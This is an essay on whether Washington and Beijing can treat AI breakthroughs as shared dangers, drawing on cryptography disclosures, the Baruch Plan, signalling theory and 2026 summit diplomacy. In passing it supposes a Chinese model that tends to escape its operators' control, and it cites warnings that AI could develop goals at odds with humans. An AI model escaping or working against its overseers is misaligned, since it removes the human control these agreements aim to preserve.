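Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, became a test of such controls at the end of 2026. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described new attacks that its Mythos Preview model had helped to find, one on a new signature scheme called HAWK and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication helped cryptographers at little risk to the public. On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattices, a kind of mathematics behind much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, says that the main attack would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten deployed systems.

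The findings that worried the government were different and remain secret. On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

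*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not tell whether every company had complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused the work, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

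Anthropic and OpenAI defended their research in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both will move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

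Geo News reports that the NSA has proposed requiring American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limiting what commercial users can do, and letting the agency see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

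Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that companies need time to repair systems before attackers learn the details, but that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a stake in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian makes the same objection in Geo News: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support this view, because if two companies could find such weaknesses within months of each other, a third probably can too.

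This is a better argument against pausing research than against keeping findings secret. Even if a Chinese laboratory is certain to find the same weakness eventually, six months of secrecy could protect companies that replace the old cryptography in that time. A pause also stops American researchers from finding out what else needs replacing. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, the pause has used up almost two thirds of the lead in this field.

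The timing is tight. Suppose American researchers reached the relevant ability at the beginning of October 2026. With a lag of 90 days, a Chinese company would reach it around the end of December. With the eight-month lag that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, it would get there around the beginning of June 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI could still be replacing their own cryptography on either date, although they plan to finish their critical systems earlier. Hospitals and small companies will probably take longer. (The October date is only an assumption.)

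Secrecy and warning also conflict. The agencies had to announce that weaknesses existed to persuade people to act. But foreign researchers now know that an AI system can find them, and can tell from the joint statement that they are not in the new post-quantum standards. The warning was probably still worth giving, since it helped many more defenders than attackers.

The warning also came closest of any part of the response to a shared proliferation control, because Chinese banks can read it and adopt stronger cryptography too, without learning how the attacks work. Beijing would find it harder to accept the proposal to give the NSA a first look at findings as a safety measure, because the agency would learn of a weakness before the public and could use it to read Chinese messages until somebody fixed it. Washington could make its intentions more believable by promising to warn the public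 within a fixed time whenever a finding affects civilian systems.

Even a quick switch to new cryptography won't protect encrypted messages that spies have already copied, because they can keep the copies until they have a way to read them.

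## Political feasibility in Washington and Beijing

Joint tests, emergency hotlines and limits on dangerous models depend on leaders agreeing to them and keeping to the agreement after the next breakthrough. Since 1945, great powers have known of several dangers to all of humanity but have mostly kept treating them as matters of national security. A government that wants to treat such a danger as shared has to convince its rival that it isn't just trying to win, and its own legislators, voters and security agencies that it isn't giving up the contest.

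### Why great powers rarely protect humanity together

Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, wrote his dissertation on why states often fail to act against threats to human survival. He built on Buzan and Wæver's idea of macrosecuritization and compared attempts to get states to treat a danger as a threat to everyone. His cases include the control of atomic energy after the Second World War, the ban on biological weapons, the ozone layer, climate change and AI.

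According to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears found that the most important factor was whether the great powers agreed or were rivals. No world authority can both speak and act for humanity, so the great powers decide together whether anyone acts. When they are rivals, each government tends to present the danger as a threat to its own nation rather than to humanity. For example, a bomb that can destroy a city gives governments a reason to own one as well as a reason to put such bombs under common control.

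Most of the past successes required governments to give up little. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, after American officials had concluded that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and an international ban followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ozone-depleting chemicals had little military value, and industry could develop substitutes. AI is more like the atomic bomb, because Washington and Beijing both expect to gain power from the same systems that might endanger them.

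One weakness of Sears's explanation is that agreement among the great powers is very close to the success it is supposed to explain. It can predict an outcome only if observers can measure the rivalry before they know the outcome. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations unconvincing and often ad hoc. They focus instead on how people think about time, because a speaker who warns of extinction is asking the audience to accept that humanity's future may be finite.

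Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a policy meant to protect humanity would do so or would instead extend somebody's power across the world. Beijing and Washington could each fairly ask this about the other's proposals. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, thinks the strategic habits of rival powers have shaped the whole discussion of national security, so that deterrence seems natural and the survival of humanity is overlooked. His remedy is to repair relations between the great powers first.

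That could take decades, and limits on the most dangerous uses of AI will probably be harder to agree on once the American and Chinese armed forces depend on it as they do on nuclear weapons, which they do not yet. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how states adopted the atomic bomb and then became unable to give it up, although relying on it is likely to lead to catastrophe in the long run.

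### Why each side suspects a call for safety

If Washington proposes that both countries slow down after a Chinese company makes a breakthrough, Beijing will suspect that the Americans want time to catch up. If Washington proposes this while it is ahead, Beijing will suspect that the Americans want to make their lead permanent. Either suspicion may be correct even if the danger is real, because a government can fear an accident and also want to win.

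Chinese reactions in 2026 included suspicion that American concern about AI was self-interested, whichever country was ahead. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first treated the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. By September, Asia Times reported, state media and commentators were saying that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

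A government is most likely to describe an AI breakthrough as a shared hazard just after a rival has surprised it, which is when its appeal is least believable. An American president who proposed joint testing after a Chinese breakthrough would be more credible if the United States had offered the same terms a year earlier, when its own companies were clearly ahead.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States made such an offer in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the Baruch Plan as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations on 14 June. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining, and would send inspectors into every country. A state that broke the rules would be punished,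 and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

The order of the steps was the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had a small arsenal. Even after destroying that arsenal, the Americans would have known how to build another, and Soviet scientists would not. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then arrange enforcement. That would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check what was happening in the Soviet Union.

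Each government's proposal required the other to make concessions first. In July 1946, while the diplomats were still negotiating, the United States exploded two atomic bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll. A United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

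In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". An official can back such a scheme because he expects the other side to refuse it and take the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe also expect secrecy to play an important part. In 1946 it kept most of the public and many officials from knowing how soon the Soviet Union could have a bomb, and the value of the American offer depended on that timing.

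A fairer plan might also have failed. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* records that when foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet side put atomic energy last on a long agenda. Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb project. This history is good evidence that an offer from the country in the lead will fail if it seems to preserve that lead, but it doesn't show whether Stalin would have accepted any offer.

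The nearest equivalent for AI would be a ban on training any model stronger than today's best. American companies would keep their models, and Chinese companies would have to stay about half a year behind permanently. Beijing would be more likely to accept a ceiling that both countries could reach, or safety tests that applied to both from the same day. Small reciprocal steps would also help, because each government could see whether the other had kept its word before conceding more.

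### How a government could prove it means it

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a state can show it wants to cooperate by doing something that an honest government would risk but that a state planning to cheat would find too risky. Promises aren't enough, because a state that planned to cheat would make the same ones.

Suppose a government that sincerely wants a joint slowdown values the agreement at 10 points. A government that only wants a chance to overtake values its rival's slowdown at 4. If a friendly gesture costs 2 points, both would make it, so it proves nothing. If it costs 12, neither would. A gesture that costs between 4 and 10 separates them, provided that it really does win the rival's cooperation. (These numbers are invented.)

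In practice, an insincere government will sometimes make a large sacrifice to appear sincere, and a sincere one will sometimes hesitate. Say Washington is 50% confident that Beijing is sincere, and that a sincere government would make a certain sacrifice 80% of the time and an insincere one 30% of the time. After seeing Beijing make it, Washington should be about 73% confident, which is above the 62.5% at which restraint became worthwhile in the game between two states. A friendly speech would hardly raise Washington's confidence, because an insincere government would give one almost as readily as a sincere one. A bare denial over a hotline proves little for the same reason.

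Kydd's best example is the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 medium-range missiles and the United States about 850, and both let inspectors watch. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. American officials who had dismissed his speeches found these steps much harder to ignore.

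China could keep the weights of a dangerous model private, even though the company that made it would lose foreign customers. The United States could use its best hacking models, under supervision, to help Chinese hospitals and power companies repair their software. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society suggests something similar, asking Washington to consider bringing China under "a protective umbrella for defensive uses". American spies could no longer use the flaws that Chinese operators had fixed, and that sacrifice would make the help more convincing than another statement about common risks.

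AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips in November 2026, on the Monday of the week Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. American officials may have had good reasons for the rule, and the timing may have been accidental. But a Chinese official trying to judge American intentions would still have given the rule more weight than anything said at the meeting.

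### COVID-19 and the search for someone to blame

COVID-19, the best recent test, suggests that visible harm to both populations is not enough to make Washington and Beijing treat a danger as a shared one. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, which let laboratories abroad start on tests and vaccines. The next day, Chinese authorities closed the responsible laboratory for "rectification". On 24 January, President Trump thanked Xi and praised China's efforts and transparency.

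Seven weeks later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". In late March the G7 foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because the United States insisted on the words "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council did not pass a resolution on the pandemic until 1 July, after China and the United States had argued at length over whether to mention the World Health Organization.

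Both governments had something to hide or excuse. Local officials in Wuhan had silenced doctors who raised the alarm, and the American government was slow to make tests available. Blaming the other country helped each government with its own public. Because the virus's origin was in dispute, Chinese officials also could not release more information without helping their accusers.

An AI accident would raise questions about where it originated and who was at fault. If an agent from a Chinese company shut down hospitals in Ohio, an American president would find it much easier to blame China than to explain why the hospitals were running old software. The two governments would be more likely to cooperate if they agreed beforehand to exchange technical facts without admitting fault, and to settle responsibility and compensation later.

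The two governments would also need to keep their specialists in contact before anything went wrong. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 to about 14 in the preceding years. A larger staff might not have changed what Chinese officials were willing to reveal, but it would have had more people to ask.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated better against smallpox, an old disease whose origin could embarrass neither government. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958 and donated large quantities of vaccine, the United States provided money and experts, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. AI risks that already exist in both the United States and China, such as criminal misuse of downloaded models, are also less likely to embarrass either government than a sudden disaster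 that investigators can trace to one company.

### What the public wants

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested three messages on American adults in a 2018 survey, published in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. One was nationalist, one warned that an AI arms race could be dangerous, and one appealed to the common humanity of Americans and Chinese. A control group read none of them. Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race.

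On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people who wanted cooperation were hardly less likely to want investment. The messages did little to change opinions, except that reading about the dangers of an arms race lowered agreement with more military investment by 27%. The appeal to common humanity had no clear effect.

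The survey's findings are useful to a politician who wants to present a breakthrough as a shared hazard. Describing a specific danger seems to work better than appealing to human unity, and voters may not demand a choice between cooperation and strength. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and respondents read each message once, with no opponent calling it naive.

Later polls show strong support for caution. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible. A poll for the Future of Life Institute that autumn found that 64% thought superintelligence should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for that position, though Gallup also found majority support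 for caution. Neither question asked people to imagine that China had just taken the lead, the situation in which their answers would matter most.

Comparable Chinese evidence is scarce. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population. People can also like AI products and still want strict safety rules. Still, the result suggests that Xi would get less public credit for slowing AI down than an American president would.

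### Laws and offices made for foreign threats

A president who wants to act quickly needs a law that allows it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze assets after declaring a national emergency. The emergency must involve an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". President Biden used the Act in August 2023 as the basis for limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology.

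If a Chinese company released a model that tended to escape its operators' control, government lawyers could fairly easily describe it as a foreign threat. If a California company released an identical model, the act would not apply to the model itself. The government would need other legal powers, and the company would have lawyers, employees and members of Congress on its side. Officials who draft an emergency order after a foreign breakthrough therefore have a legal reason to stress where the model came from.

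Other laws do not have this requirement. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make American developers report the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The emergency powers act can also serve a shared purpose. For example, a president could use it to freeze the assets of a foreign criminal gang that attacks hospitals in both the United States and China. The legal bias makes the competitive framing easier to use, but not compulsory.

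In June 2026 the American government responded to a domestic AI hazard by restricting foreigners. According to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Mythos-class models. The ban applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it included Claude Fable 5, the milder version for ordinary customers. The order still allowed American citizens to use the models, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone. An American ransomware gang is as dangerous as a foreign one, so the order fitted the available legal power better than it fitted the risk. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

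The same preference appears in how governments divide up work. The House of Representatives has a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party but none on dangers the two countries share. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special approval. Supporters of joint AI testing would need to prevent a similar rule for CAISI.

China's security agencies have their own reasons to treat a foreign AI breakthrough as hostile. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major risks from AI in the journal of China's internet regulator. The first, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), was a threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" from hostile forces spreading rumours. Washington can't cooperate with Beijing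 against that risk, because much of what Chen's ministry would call harmful information is free speech in the United States.

### The argument that China won't slow down

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America has to slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Many of the people who told him this also said they weren't experts on China, although the whole argument depends on what China would do.

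In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first. He added that American companies had nonetheless found the supposed race useful for arguing against regulation and for public support. He feared that the race would become real if enough people acted on the belief in it, since Chinese leaders would respond to an American race whether or not they had planned one.

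His evidence about China is dated. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the heads of Chinese AI companies now speak openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence.

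A company's ambition doesn't establish that its government has the same plan. Even if Beijing now wants to win an AI race, it may want to partly because of American rhetoric and chip controls. The warning that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling is therefore easier to defend than the claim that the race was a fiction. But American officials can't test that warning by looking at what China is doing now, because they would need to know what China would have done if Washington had spoken differently.

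### How other governments responded to Mythos

Mythos reversed the usual roles because the breakthrough was American, and other governments had to decide whether it was a shared danger or a competitive loss.

Beijing moved from suspicion to concern. Lee explains in DigiChina's forum that Chinese officials came to fear that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, leaving its telephone networks and transport systems exposed. She thinks this gives China a real incentive to support common practices on misuse, cyberattacks that escalate and crisis communication. But she also notes that Beijing sees AI agents as an opportunity to leap ahead, so it will probably write stricter rules while speeding up development.

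Chen's September article combined the two framings. He cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. He also complained about foreign export controls and closed models, and called AI an "international public good". Martin reports that the day after the article, China's internet regulator issued a new version of its non-binding AI governance framework, which treats loss of control as a core risk.

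Days before Chen's article, Anthropic published a report about a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for unknown software flaws. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan and said the group had found several flaws in a major security product. If the identification is right, an American model gave students in China abilities that both governments would like to keep from amateurs.

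The June order probably shaped Europe's reaction more than the model itself did. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the order cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept a preview version. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described the response as a "wake-up call", the phrase Trump had used about DeepSeek. Washington could defend the order as a safety measure, but it gave allies a reason to want their own models. They would have had less reason if Washington had let agencies that defend networks keep their access.

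Elsewhere, Mythos made governments more willing to regulate. Bhutia writes in *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, an Indian magazine article, that governments were giving up a hands-off approach as fears about hacking grew, and cites an order by Trump for screening models before release. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that frontier models could change attack and defence within months. Mythos persuaded many of these governments that AI was dangerous, but they mostly acted alone or with allies, and fewer were persuaded to treat their rivals as partners in dealing with the danger.

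### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Meeting | What came of it on AI |
|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks on AI; no joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Busan, October 2025 | A trade deal between Trump and Xi |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Discussion of an AI safety protocol |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents |
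| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A call by Xi for human control; "joint guardrails", in Trump's words |

At Geneva the American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. No second round followed under Biden. The agreement in Lima was short and had no means of verification, but it was the first time the two presidents had accepted a common limit on AI. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither wanted to let AI control its nuclear weapons.

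Trump and Xi put trade first when they met in Busan. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments, including promises to act on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, end limits on rare earth exports, and stop retaliating against American chip companies. In DigiChina's forum, Triolo describes the underlying promise as one to avoid steps that the other side would see as a major escalation. He thought the Beijing summit failed to reaffirm it.

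Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more positive, and credited the Beijing summit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. Triolo may have been less positive partly because he wanted relief from export controls, on which the two governments had made little progress.

China has also tried to build new institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Days earlier the Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, and that September an American official told the United Nations that Washington rejected centralised international control of AI. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at its Shanghai conference in July 2026. The proposed body could help poorer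 countries get AI and have a say in its rules. It would also increase Chinese influence, so Washington is unlikely to accept it as the place for the two countries to settle safety questions.

Trump's position shifted in the autumn of 2026. In mid-September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That month he also agreed to the channel for incidents, although Berkowitz notes that Trump had said the main thing in AI was beating China. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Putting an intelligence chief in charge may give the subject more weight in Washington, but he is poorly placed to reassure Beijing.

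Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. The next day, jacquesthibs reports, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Trump's two statements are compatible if by guardrails he means a few limits on military use and criminal access, and the regulation he opposes is general rules for companies, but he has not said exactly what he means.

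The two governments also described the meeting differently. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI's security risks and that Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. It omits the agreement on military decisions that Bessent announced. In Bessent's version, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which leaves a lot of room for argument about smaller ones. American commanders can't rely on that wording until Beijing confirms it.

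Three days before the summit, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay with a stronger warning than Xi gave in public. It said an "intelligence explosion" could lead AI to develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. As jacquesthibs points out, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down.

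The essay matters because officials across China read the journal to learn what they can safely say. A ministry that wants joint testing can now cite a party publication. But by Kydd's reasoning, the essay is weak evidence of what Xi would give up, because a government that wanted only to slow the Americans could publish it too.

Human control has been the most durable idea. Biden and Xi applied it to nuclear weapons in 2024, and according to Bessent, Trump and Xi have extended it to other major military decisions, even though Trump rejected much of Biden's AI policy. It appeals to political leaders and generals because it protects their own authority, and neither group wants a machine to start a war. Proposals for companies to delay profitable models have no such natural supporters.

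Working-level contacts could help the arrangements outlast a single friendly meeting. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in September that the emphasis on such contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Officials who talk every month have a reason to defend the talks when relations worsen, and they know whom to call.

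The AI talks still depend on the trade talks. The September summit extended the trade truce by only two months. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip limits, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as threats to the thaw. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami, where they may have to settle both the tariff cuts and the truce. If they fail, Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue in protest, as it has often done with military talks.
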